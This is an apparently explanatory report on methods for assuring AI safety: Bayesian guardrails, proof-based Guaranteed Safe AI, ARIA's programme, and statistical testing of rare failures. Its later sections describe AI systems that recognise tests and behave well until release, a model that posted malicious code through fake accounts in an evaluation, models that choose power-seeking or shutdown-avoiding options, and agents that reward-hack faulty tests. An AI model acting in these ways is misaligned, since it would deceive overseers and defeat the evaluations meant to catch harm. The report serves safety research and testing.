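A geometric version of the argument treats a predictor as a point with one coordinate for each question it might answer. In the simplest case, predictors with equal loss form a sphere around the honest one. Suppose there are a million questions, 10,000 of which matter for a particular harm. On average, those 10,000 questions account for 1% of a predictor's total squared error. It follows from the formula in Bengio and colleagues' appendix that the share of predictors with 2% or more of their error on those questions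 is below 10^-849. Dangerous predictors are rare in this sense, and their share shrinks exponentially as the number of questions grows.

But a neural network computes all its answers from the same parameters, so a single flaw can cause thousands of related errors. If one in a million predictors at some level of loss underrates psychological harm everywhere, badly enough to be dangerous, then R is at least one in a million, however many users there are. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem does not assume errors are independent, and acknowledge that dangerous predictors may not be rare if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors vary a lot with little change in loss.

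Nobody has measured R. Searching for dangerous predictors could show that R is large, but failing to find any would not prove that it is small. Direct sampling also cannot reach the levels of loss that matter most, because nobody can expect to find a network as accurate as a trained one by generating networks at random.

### No reward for consequences

The argument that C is small depends on consequence-invariance, which means that training never rewards the predictor for what its answers bring about. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict a World Cup match correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly. Training on a fixed set of past data gives the predictor no such incentive, because nothing its answers cause can affect its score.

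The formal definition of consequence invariance involves swapping future outcomes that the prior treats as equally likely. Training must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In one example, a number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the probability of "up" that the predictor publishes becomes the real probability, within limits. A predictor with a hidden aim could steer the number to 5 by publishing a high probability of "up" when the number is below 5 and a low one when it is above 5. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because any pull towards 5 above zero requires an equal pull towards -5 below zero. It could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. The honest predictor is provably invariant, but a partly trained one may not be, so the requirement applies only to the training.

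This removes an obvious reason for C to be large, but it doesn't limit C. Training also favours networks that are easy to reach from the starting point, which might happen to be dangerous more often than others. Bengio and colleagues think a large accidental effect is unlikely, but they assume a limit on C rather than deriving one. For readers who reject this assumption, they offer the weaker result that the system becomes safe as training approaches the honest predictor, provided the honest predictor's own guardrail is good enough. Like Resolution's asymptotic guarantees for debate, this result doesn't specify how much training is enough.

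### What the argument leaves out

The theorem measures danger by the honest predictor's beliefs, which can be wrong. If the data contains no sign of a hazard, an honest predictor will miss it, and the theorem will not count the result as dangerous. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, hostile queries, rigged data, or groups of interacting predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

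Small risks can also accumulate. The guardrail evaluates each answer separately, but if each answer raises the odds of harm by 0.1% and the increases compound, 10,000 answers multiply the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that even the honest predictor's guardrail keeps the total risk acceptable.

The argument does not cover agents built on the predictor either. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that "the same kind of math" could be used to train an agent with such guarantees. Those guarantees would need a new argument because, according to the 2026 paper, training the predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure it was designed to avoid.

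### Objections and replies

Some predictions change what they predict. Suppose that publishing a 5% chance of a bank's failure keeps depositors calm and makes 5% correct, while publishing 90% starts a run on the bank and makes 90% correct. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor should treat publication as an action and estimate its effects, while separate code uses explicit, audited rules to choose among forecasts that would prove correct if published, for instance by picking the less harmful one. People can then inspect how the choice is made, but the system as a whole is influencing events through its choice of forecast, and people have to get the rules right.

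Another worry is that the predictor might contain knowledge that its answers do not reveal. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* explains that training normally needs examples of whatever people will later ask about, and there may be none for hidden causes. Bengio proposes expressing hidden causes as ordinary sentences, in the same language as the data. The predictor gives each sentence a probability and uses these probabilities to form its answer, so people can read the reasoning. Bengio and colleagues admit that knowledge which does not fit into sentences could stay hidden. They argue that it could do serious harm only through coordinated errors, so in these cases their reply depends on R and C being small.

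Neural networks also only approximate the calculations in the theorems. Bengio and colleagues answer that approximation errors do not by themselves push the predictor towards harm, and that safety margins and withheld answers can allow for them. This argument is reasonable for scattered errors, but they concede that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare queries, and an agent could search for those queries. If a guardrail wrongly approves one in a million harmful plans, an agent that examines ten million of them can expect to find ten that pass. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem. The soundness guarantee of an interactive proof, by contrast, holds even when the prover searches for mistakes.

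Finally, someone has to define harm. In the 2026 design, developers describe it in ordinary language, and the predictor can account for several interpretations, so a worrying one makes the guardrail stricter. This helps with ambiguous wording, but not if the developers leave out something important, such as the gradual loss of human influence, or if people disagree about what is harmful. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition open, and remark that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

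They also assume that withholding an answer is the safe option, which may be false when a doctor urgently needs one. A guardrail that only compares the risk of answering with the risk of not answering does not count the good an answer might do.

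## Guaranteed Safe AI: a proof checked against a model of the world

A Bayesian guardrail estimates the risk of each action as it comes up. If engineers can describe an AI system's surroundings mathematically, they can instead try to prove in advance that the system will never cause certain outcomes there. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed this as a general approach to AI safety. Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors. The approach has three parts:

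- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Without a world model, a proof can only relate a system's outputs to its inputs. It might show that a controller never sends the command "close the valve" at night, but not that a tank never overheats.

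### A proof about a heated tank

Suppose an AI system controls the cooling of a tank that is now 10 degrees above its target temperature. In the world model, each minute the cooling removes at least a fifth of the excess and disturbances add at most 3 degrees. An excess of T degrees therefore becomes at most 0.8T + 3 a minute later. The specification is that the excess never exceeds 20 degrees.

The proof takes one line. If the excess is at most 20 now, it will be at most 0.8 × 20 + 3 = 19 in a minute, so a tank that starts at 10 never passes 20. The proof covers every pattern of disturbances for as long as the system runs, which no test could do. Nobody has to understand the AI system, because a simple program can override it whenever the AI would remove less than a fifth of the excess.

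But if disturbances can really add 5 degrees a minute, the excess can go from 10 to 13, 15.4, 17.3, 18.9 and then 20.1, breaking the limit within five minutes. The proof is still valid, but its model of the tank is wrong. The specification may also leave something out, so that an AI system could meet it by flooding the building to keep the tank cool.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for errors in the model. Suppose that at each step there is a probability of at most ε that the world model is wrong, given that it has been right so far. If someone has proved that the specification holds in the model for n steps, it holds in reality with probability at least (1 - ε)^n. With one step per minute, the bound gives these figures:

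| Chance of a model error per minute | Guarantee for a day | Guarantee for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 24% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in a million | 99.86% | 59% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99.5% |

The real risk may be lower, since many errors in a model do no harm. But ε is hard to estimate. An estimate from ordinary operation may be far too low for an AI system that searches through many plans, because the search may find the model's mistakes, just as it could find a guardrail's. Making the verifier more reliable doesn't help with this.

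### How rigorous each part can be

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned model, tested against models that people have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system that nobody can inspect | Standardised tests |
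| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same, guided by the system's internal states |
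| 6 | | Hand-written rules for safety as a whole | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof that people can read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts a guarantee as strong only if the verifier is at level 8 or above. It treats level 9 as enough for formal proofs, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read, because people can read the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long.

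Most dangerous situations involve people, and a model that predicted people accurately would amount to an AGI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of actions people might take and proving that the specification holds for all of them. This is safer than guessing what people will do, but it can make the proof impossible. If the set includes an operator draining the coolant, no controller can keep the tank below its limit.

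### The claim that proof is the only path

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro had argued for a more ambitious plan, in which AI discovers useful algorithms and turns them into "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Computer chips would run only this code. People would control the specifications, and AI could write the code and the proofs but not the proof checker.

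Their example is a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design and release a virus. The design software would reject any design without a safety proof, and chips would not run uncertified AI programs. DNA synthesis machines and drones would also require proofs. The attack would fail even if one of these barriers were missing.

Most of this software would not consist of neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. They would use networks to learn and then extract what the networks had learned. In a small example Tegmark has described, a network learned to add numbers. An automated tool analyzed the network and produced a Python program, and the researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones that were not in the network's training data.

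Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proving AI systems safe is probably the only way to avoid existential risk. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation those axioms allow. Because computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful and hostile AGI may find.

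The conclusion is right for a computer whose every state and rule is written down, because an exhaustive check would either find a violation or prove that there is none. But such a check can take impossibly long, and so can finding a violation. For example, the claim that nobody can open a digital lock without being told its 128-bit key is false, because someone might guess the key. The chance is about 3 in 10^39 per guess, so people rely on such locks anyway. The plan also has to accept tiny probabilities of failure, because it uses cryptographic signatures, which someone could in principle forge by guessing.

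The theorem is less helpful outside the computer, because nobody has a complete set of axioms for people or materials. If no proof exists that a tank is safe, the reason may be only that the axioms don't cover whether anyone can drain the coolant.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that people without a proof would have to rely on evidence, which an adversary can fake. This is a better argument for proofs, but it also applies to the world model. People rely on measurements to conclude that disturbances add at most 3 degrees, and an adversary could fake those measurements.

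### AI now writes the proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro admitted in 2023 that no AI system could yet verify programs well enough for their plan. The best system they cited had proved 82.6% of the theorems in one mathematical library. By late 2025, Tegmark was reporting success rates for verified programming that ranged from 27% in Lean to 82% in Dafny. AI has become much better at verified programming since then.

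Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, largely by itself. It has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had been working together on a computer-checked proof since 2024. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified, followed in November.

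Intermediate theorems make the search for a proof much easier. Suppose a proof requires 40 yes-or-no choices in a row, which can be made in about a trillion ways. If someone can state the right theorem at the halfway point, the search splits into two searches of 20 choices each, with about two million possibilities in total. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to be good at finding such theorems.

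AI can now also verify software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries that nobody had written with proofs in mind. This number is a count rather than a success rate, so it can't be compared directly with Tegmark's figures.

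Developers already tested the libraries by "fuzzing", or feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The project turned these tests into theorems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude proved, for 239 test programs, that no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash or a memory error. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

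According to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), the proofs are about 180 million lines long, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression program, follows its published standard.

AI can do this even though it often makes mistakes. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, pointed out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. Eleven months later, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wrote that this had happened, but that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

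### Deciding what to prove

The libraries were unusually convenient to verify because their existing tests showed what to prove. Everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash, and zlib has a written standard. Without such a starting point, it can take more work to state the claim precisely than to prove it.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, for example, people had to compare every definition in the formal version of a paper with its informal meaning. Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, so the team spent most of its time revising them.

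A proof also covers only what people include in it. In 2025 Succinct and another company set out to verify the main components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces evidence that a program ran correctly. Gunton describes the security properties they established, some known limitations, and several gaps found later.

In another case, the cryptography firm Symbolic Software (2026) criticised the makers of a formally verified encryption library that had produced wrong outputs. The bug was in a lower-level component that the library used, so the makers could truthfully say it was outside the main library, but that did not help anyone whose data it had corrupted. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, recommends stating exactly what a proof covers and what it assumes.

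A system can fail even when all its code works. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) reports that thieves took $292 million from the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO after compromising a single outside party that confirmed its messages. That party signed a forged message, and the software accepted it, as designed. A proof that the software followed its rules would not have prevented the theft.

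### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched. The programme began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to make other AI safe to use in systems such as power grids. ARIA hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

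ARIA has since cancelled the programme's £18 million machine-learning project and put the money into tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that new AI models were improving faster than expected, so the necessary abilities would probably arrive without the agency's help.

ARIA then cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Ammann (2026), who now directs the programme, adds in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Both are serious problems for the original plan, because a gatekeeper can't restrain an AI system that someone runs without one.

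ARIA has reported few results so far. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. Eight cybersecurity projects are sharing £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

The cybersecurity work has a good precedent in an earlier programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, which put formally verified software into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The verified parts withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. People had to write the proofs, and this became much harder as systems grew. Ammann expects AI to remove much of that effort.

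For physical systems, Ammann's plan relies on certificates. The inequality for the tank is a simple example. It proves that the temperature stays within its limit, and anyone can check it in seconds. Finding a certificate for a power grid is far harder, but people can train a neural network to search for one and check the result with a small, trusted program. The certificate still depends on the model of the grid. For complicated scientific models, such as those of epidemics, Ammann says it may be necessary to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct.

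### Dickson's critique

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs are very unlikely to provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, because they apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to check its software for bugs, but they had no proof that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of that risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

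Dickson's main example of a threat too complicated to model is harmful DNA. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone might require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need data about the body's starting state. A map of a millionth of a human brain took 1.4 petabytes, so at that rate a map of the whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

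Even with a perfect proof about a DNA synthesis machine, a buyer would have to know that their machine is the one the proof describes, with no defects or hidden changes. Checking this could mean taking it apart. Users of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann treats it as an open problem whether a proof applies to the system actually in use.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with models or specifications, at least until superintelligence arrived, by which time it would be too late. AI has since helped with proofs, as predicted. The prediction about models and specifications looks less certain now that some forecasters expect superintelligence within a few years, but the advances of 2026 were mostly in proving claims that people had already stated precisely.

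### Narrower claims and stronger defences

A commenter on Dickson's post replied that nobody needs to simulate a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed DNA machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, which requires only a list of pathogens and a way of comparing sequences. They also suggested computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in certain places or stop after a set time. These are much more realistic goals. But the list of pathogens would not include one that an AI system had just invented.

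In the discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro answers that it doesn't matter that no algorithm can verify every program, because people can design systems to be verifiable. He adds that physicists already know the basic laws behind everyday events. Another participant objects that nobody could predict from those laws alone exactly how water freezes under pressure, so engineers rely on measurements and safety margins. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

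"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" answers the objection that the world is too complicated to model. It argues that an AI system would have to carry out complicated plans reliably to be dangerous, and that if it can predict the world that well, a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. However, an attacker needs to understand only one route to success and can adjust its plan along the way, while a guarantee has to cover every route in advance.

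It is also easier to prove that a program does what its owner wants than that it harms nobody else. One participant in the discussion gives the example of an old database server on the internet with an unknown bug. A program might trigger the bug through a series of normal requests. To rule this out, the proof would have to describe all the other software that the program might contact.

Omohundro's answer is to protect the things an AI system might attack. The owner of the database could prove that no series of requests breaks it, without knowing anything about the attacker. This is probably the best use of formal proofs against powerful AI, and close to what ARIA now funds. But it covers only the systems people manage to protect. Another participant pointed out that a hostile AGI could build its own factories in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this problem is "potentially huge", and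 said his long-term designs require every AI system to run on a single proven infrastructure. That would take the kind of international agreement that ARIA now considers less likely.

Developers might also avoid general AI and use AI only to produce verified tools. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports such tools but argues that they can't replace work on AI safety, partly because developers who gave up general AI would be uncompetitive.

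### Specifying a benefit

AI can help people write specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose and criticise specifications, and to find cases where two of them conflict. For the tank, it might point out that the specification allows flooding. People can check such a warning without trusting the AI system that gave it. But if the system gives no warning, they can't tell whether the specification is complete or the system has overlooked or deliberately withheld a problem.

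"Benefits humans" is close to level 7 in the table, a specification that covers everything people might want. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for more. This rules out "make people as well off as possible" as a specification.

A more modest specification might limit the probability that people end up worse off than if the system had done nothing. Ammann's plan includes such comparisons. Someone would have to decide what counts as worse off and how much risk is acceptable. ARIA has sought proposals on how the people affected could make these choices together. The world model would also have to predict what would have happened without the system, which nobody can observe.

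The gradual loss of human influence would be especially hard to rule out with such a proof. A cautious world model has to include everything that voters, firms and officials might plausibly do, including handing their decisions to AI one at a time. Some outcomes in the model would therefore violate the specification unless the system could stop people from doing so, and a system with that power would itself reduce their control.

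## Testing and the estimation of rare failures

Developers who have no proof about an AI system can still run it many times and count its failures. They need a way to recognise a failure, but not a model of the world or an understanding of the system. If the trials are independent and resemble real use, a long run of successes supports an upper bound on the system's failure rate.

A system that fails with probability p on each trial passes n trials in a row with probability (1 - p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure, or 4.7 billion with one failure.

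Each extra round of an interactive proof reduces its soundness error by a constant factor, whereas halving the limit that testing puts on a failure rate takes twice as many trials. Fifty rounds of Rabin's primality test reduce the error to at most 2^-100. It would take about 4 × 10^30 trials to put the same limit on a failure rate by testing.

The 95% figure also depends on the developer running the test only once. A system that fails 1% of the time passes all 300 trials about one time in 20. If a developer keeps making changes that don't help and repeating the test, the chance of at least one clean run is above 50% after 14 attempts.

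### Life-critical software

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. They wanted flight software with a probability of failure between 10^-7 and 10^-9 for flights of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such software. Software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs, on average, for about 10 billion hours between failures.

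| Copies running at once | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Developers usually fix each bug they find, so they might hope to predict a program's later reliability from how its failure rate has fallen. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Across the experiment's six programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

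Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that if one failed, another might still work. If two versions each fail on one input in 100,000, and do so independently, both fail together on only one in 10 billion. But programmers may make the same mistakes, and measuring how often two versions fail together takes as much testing as the method was meant to avoid. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments could not justify the assumption of independence at these levels of reliability.

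AI models are easier to test than flight computers in one respect, because many copies can be tested at once. Language models in use already answer billions of queries a day, so three billion short trials are feasible. Judging the answers is harder, since a person who spent a minute on each would need about 25,000 working years. An AI grader would be faster, but the bound would then cover only failures that the grader can detect. Testing time is again a problem for long tasks, because three billion week-long trials would take a million copies 57 years.

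### What prior knowledge adds

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose testers start with no reason to expect any particular failure rate, and a system then runs for t hours without failing. The probability that it survives another s hours is about t/(t + s). A year without failure gives only even odds of a second such year, and 99% confidence in the next year would take 99 years of testing without failure.

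Testers can do better if they have other evidence. Later Bayesian work by Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues allows for the possibility that a program has no faults. Suppose testers are 90% sure of this before testing, perhaps because they mostly trust a proof of it. After a million successful trials, the probability that the next million also succeed is at least 97%, whatever they believe about the failure rate of a faulty program. The probability that the program never fails is at least 90%. Most of this assurance comes from the initial 90%, which the tests barely raise if the only possible faults are ones that very rarely cause failures.

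Littlewood and John Rushby applied the idea to a complicated system with a simple backup. If the main system fails on one input in 10,000, and the backup has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing any fault, the chance that both fail on a given input is at most one in 10 million. The program that overrides the AI controlling the heated tank could be a backup of this kind. Thirty thousand trials could support the first figure, and a proof might support the second. But multiplying the two figures is justified only if the doubts about the two systems are unrelated. If the engineers misunderstood how the tank heats up, both systems might fail at once.

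### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Ordinary tests record only whether a system failed, not how close it came. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that a randomly sampled answer to a query shows a certain behaviour. A query that gets a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts will probably look safe if a tester tries it once, but it is much riskier than one that gets a dangerous answer once in a billion.

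Their method uses the ten test queries with the highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. It relies on a result from the statistics of extreme values that the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. Under this assumption, if the highest probability is 10^-k, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies k by the same factor.

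Suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. The exponent k falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is 2/3.

| Queries | Highest probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer who saw no dangerous answer in 1,000 queries could therefore learn that one was likely soon after release. Even if each query has only a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one in a million queries is about 63%.

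The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

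However, the average error was a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average, which is a large error in a forecast meant for deciding whether a release is safe.

A second experiment tested whether instructions from a developer, such as telling a model to act as a health assistant, would make the model choose actions that gained power, avoided shutdown or copied its parameters elsewhere. The model answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different instructions. Where no tested instruction had made the bad choice more likely than not, forecasts of that choice's highest probability were wrong by 14 percentage points on average. The model's quiz answers may also be a poor guide to what it does when it can act.

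Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries as they tested, and drew both sets of queries from the same source. They acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The method also assumes that the worst queries in a large set are more extreme versions of the worst in a small one. If a model has a hidden loyalty that only a secret phrase activates, the ten worst ordinary queries won't reveal it.

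### Looking inside the model

Testers who can examine a model's internal calculations may be able to estimate the probability of an output they have never seen. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded. For each combination of three small language models and eight sources of random text, they estimated how likely the model was to produce a particular token (a word or part of a word).

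They first found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source. They then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, simply counting how often a token appeared would almost always give an estimate of zero.

Two of their methods used importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the test and then corrects the estimated failure rate to match real use. Suppose a model fails only when ten independent features all appear in its input, and each appears in a tenth of real inputs. The model then fails on one in 10 billion real inputs. If a tester generates inputs in which each feature appears 90% of the time, the model fails on about 35% of them. Each failing input is about 3.5 billion times more common in the test than in real use, so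 the tester divides 35% by 3.5 billion and gets one in 10 billion.

This works only if the search finds failing inputs. Wu and Hilton guided the search with the model's internal gradients, which show how changing each token would affect the output. When the search found no failing inputs, the estimate was zero. They give the example of a model that calculates a cryptographic code for its input. Nobody could find an input that gives a particular 256-bit code, although treating the codes as random puts the probability of getting that code at about 2^-256.

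Their other methods therefore don't require finding a failure. The better one splits the model's internal state into two parts and assumes that they vary independently. Suppose each part has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being in a dangerous range, and the model fails when both are. In 65,536 runs, each part is in that range about six or seven times, but almost never both in the same run. Pairing every observed first part with every observed second part gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate the joint probability at one in 100 million. If the parts are related and are both in that range once in a million runs, the estimate is 100 times too low, and the test runs would probably not reveal the error.

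Importance sampling gave the best estimates in these experiments. Recombining internal states came next, and the simplest method, fitting a bell curve, was barely better than a constant guess. But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities for a real system.

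Parulekar and Liu propose another method, which divides one very rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-100-million event might consist of eight steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before. The method finds internal states that pass the first step, varies them to find some that pass the second, and so on. It was more accurate than recombination on two of the three models and about equal on the third. Recombination did better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate rare risks, and a safety tester might well prefer it for that reason.

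Both groups studied small models and looked only at single tokens, which developers could block. A dangerous plan would involve thousands of tokens and interactions with the outside world. These estimates also have no proven limit on their error, unlike the 3/n rule, which is a theorem about independent trials. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reorganised its work around a more concrete goal. It aims to predict a network's average output from its internals more accurately than random sampling can with the same amount of computation. Such a method would help most with failures too rare for sampling to find.

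### A system that recognises the test

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, argued in *Science* in 2024 that testing cannot show that a sufficiently capable agent with long-term plans is safe. Such an agent might realise it is being tested and behave well until it is released. A test that gave it a real opportunity to take power might reveal more, but would be dangerous. They concluded that governments should not allow developers to build such agents.

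The 3/n rule shows how much it could matter if a system recognises tests. Suppose a system passes three billion trials but recognises 99.9% of them as tests, and behaves well in those however it would behave in real use. Only the other three million trials are informative, so the upper limit on its failure rate in real use is one in a million instead of one in a billion. If it recognises every test, the trials set no limit at all. Testers may not know how many tests the system recognised, because a system that hides its aims can also hide that it suspects it is being tested.

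This is already a practical problem. Claude Mythos 5 was the worst-behaved model in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation in which a Claude agent posted malicious code and a second agent vouched for it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic agree about this but disagree about why newer models did better. The improvement might come from better training or from the models recognising the evaluation, and good test results are consistent with both explanations.

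Training can cause a similar problem without deliberate deception. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

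Wu and Hilton suggest using internal estimates to get around a system's ability to recognise tests. Testers would choose a source of inputs broad enough to give some probability, however small, to every situation the system might meet, and then estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour. The system would not have to believe that any particular test was real. But if the source produces a particular real situation with probability 10^-30, only an estimate below 10^-30 could rule out misbehaviour there. The methods tested so far have estimated probabilities down to 10^-9.

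Developers can collect enormous numbers of records from real use, and these records avoid the problem that tests may differ from deployment. They are most useful for failures that people can survive and correct. But an agent waiting for a rare chance to take power would have a perfect record until the chance came.

### Agents that influence one another

The 3/n rule also requires independent trials, and agents that read each other's work are not independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed. The agent could submit correct code, report the faulty test, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to pass that test.

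| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Saw only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| Saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| In a network of 256, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256, with at least one | 44% |

A developer who tested each of these agents by itself would have badly underestimated how often they cheat in teams. The underestimate is even greater for harm that requires many agents to misbehave. As a rough illustration, suppose harm occurs only if all ten members of a team cheat, and each has a 4% chance of cheating on its own. If they act independently, the chance of harm is about one in 100 trillion. If one cheat is enough to make each of the others cheat with probability 94%, the chance is about 19%.

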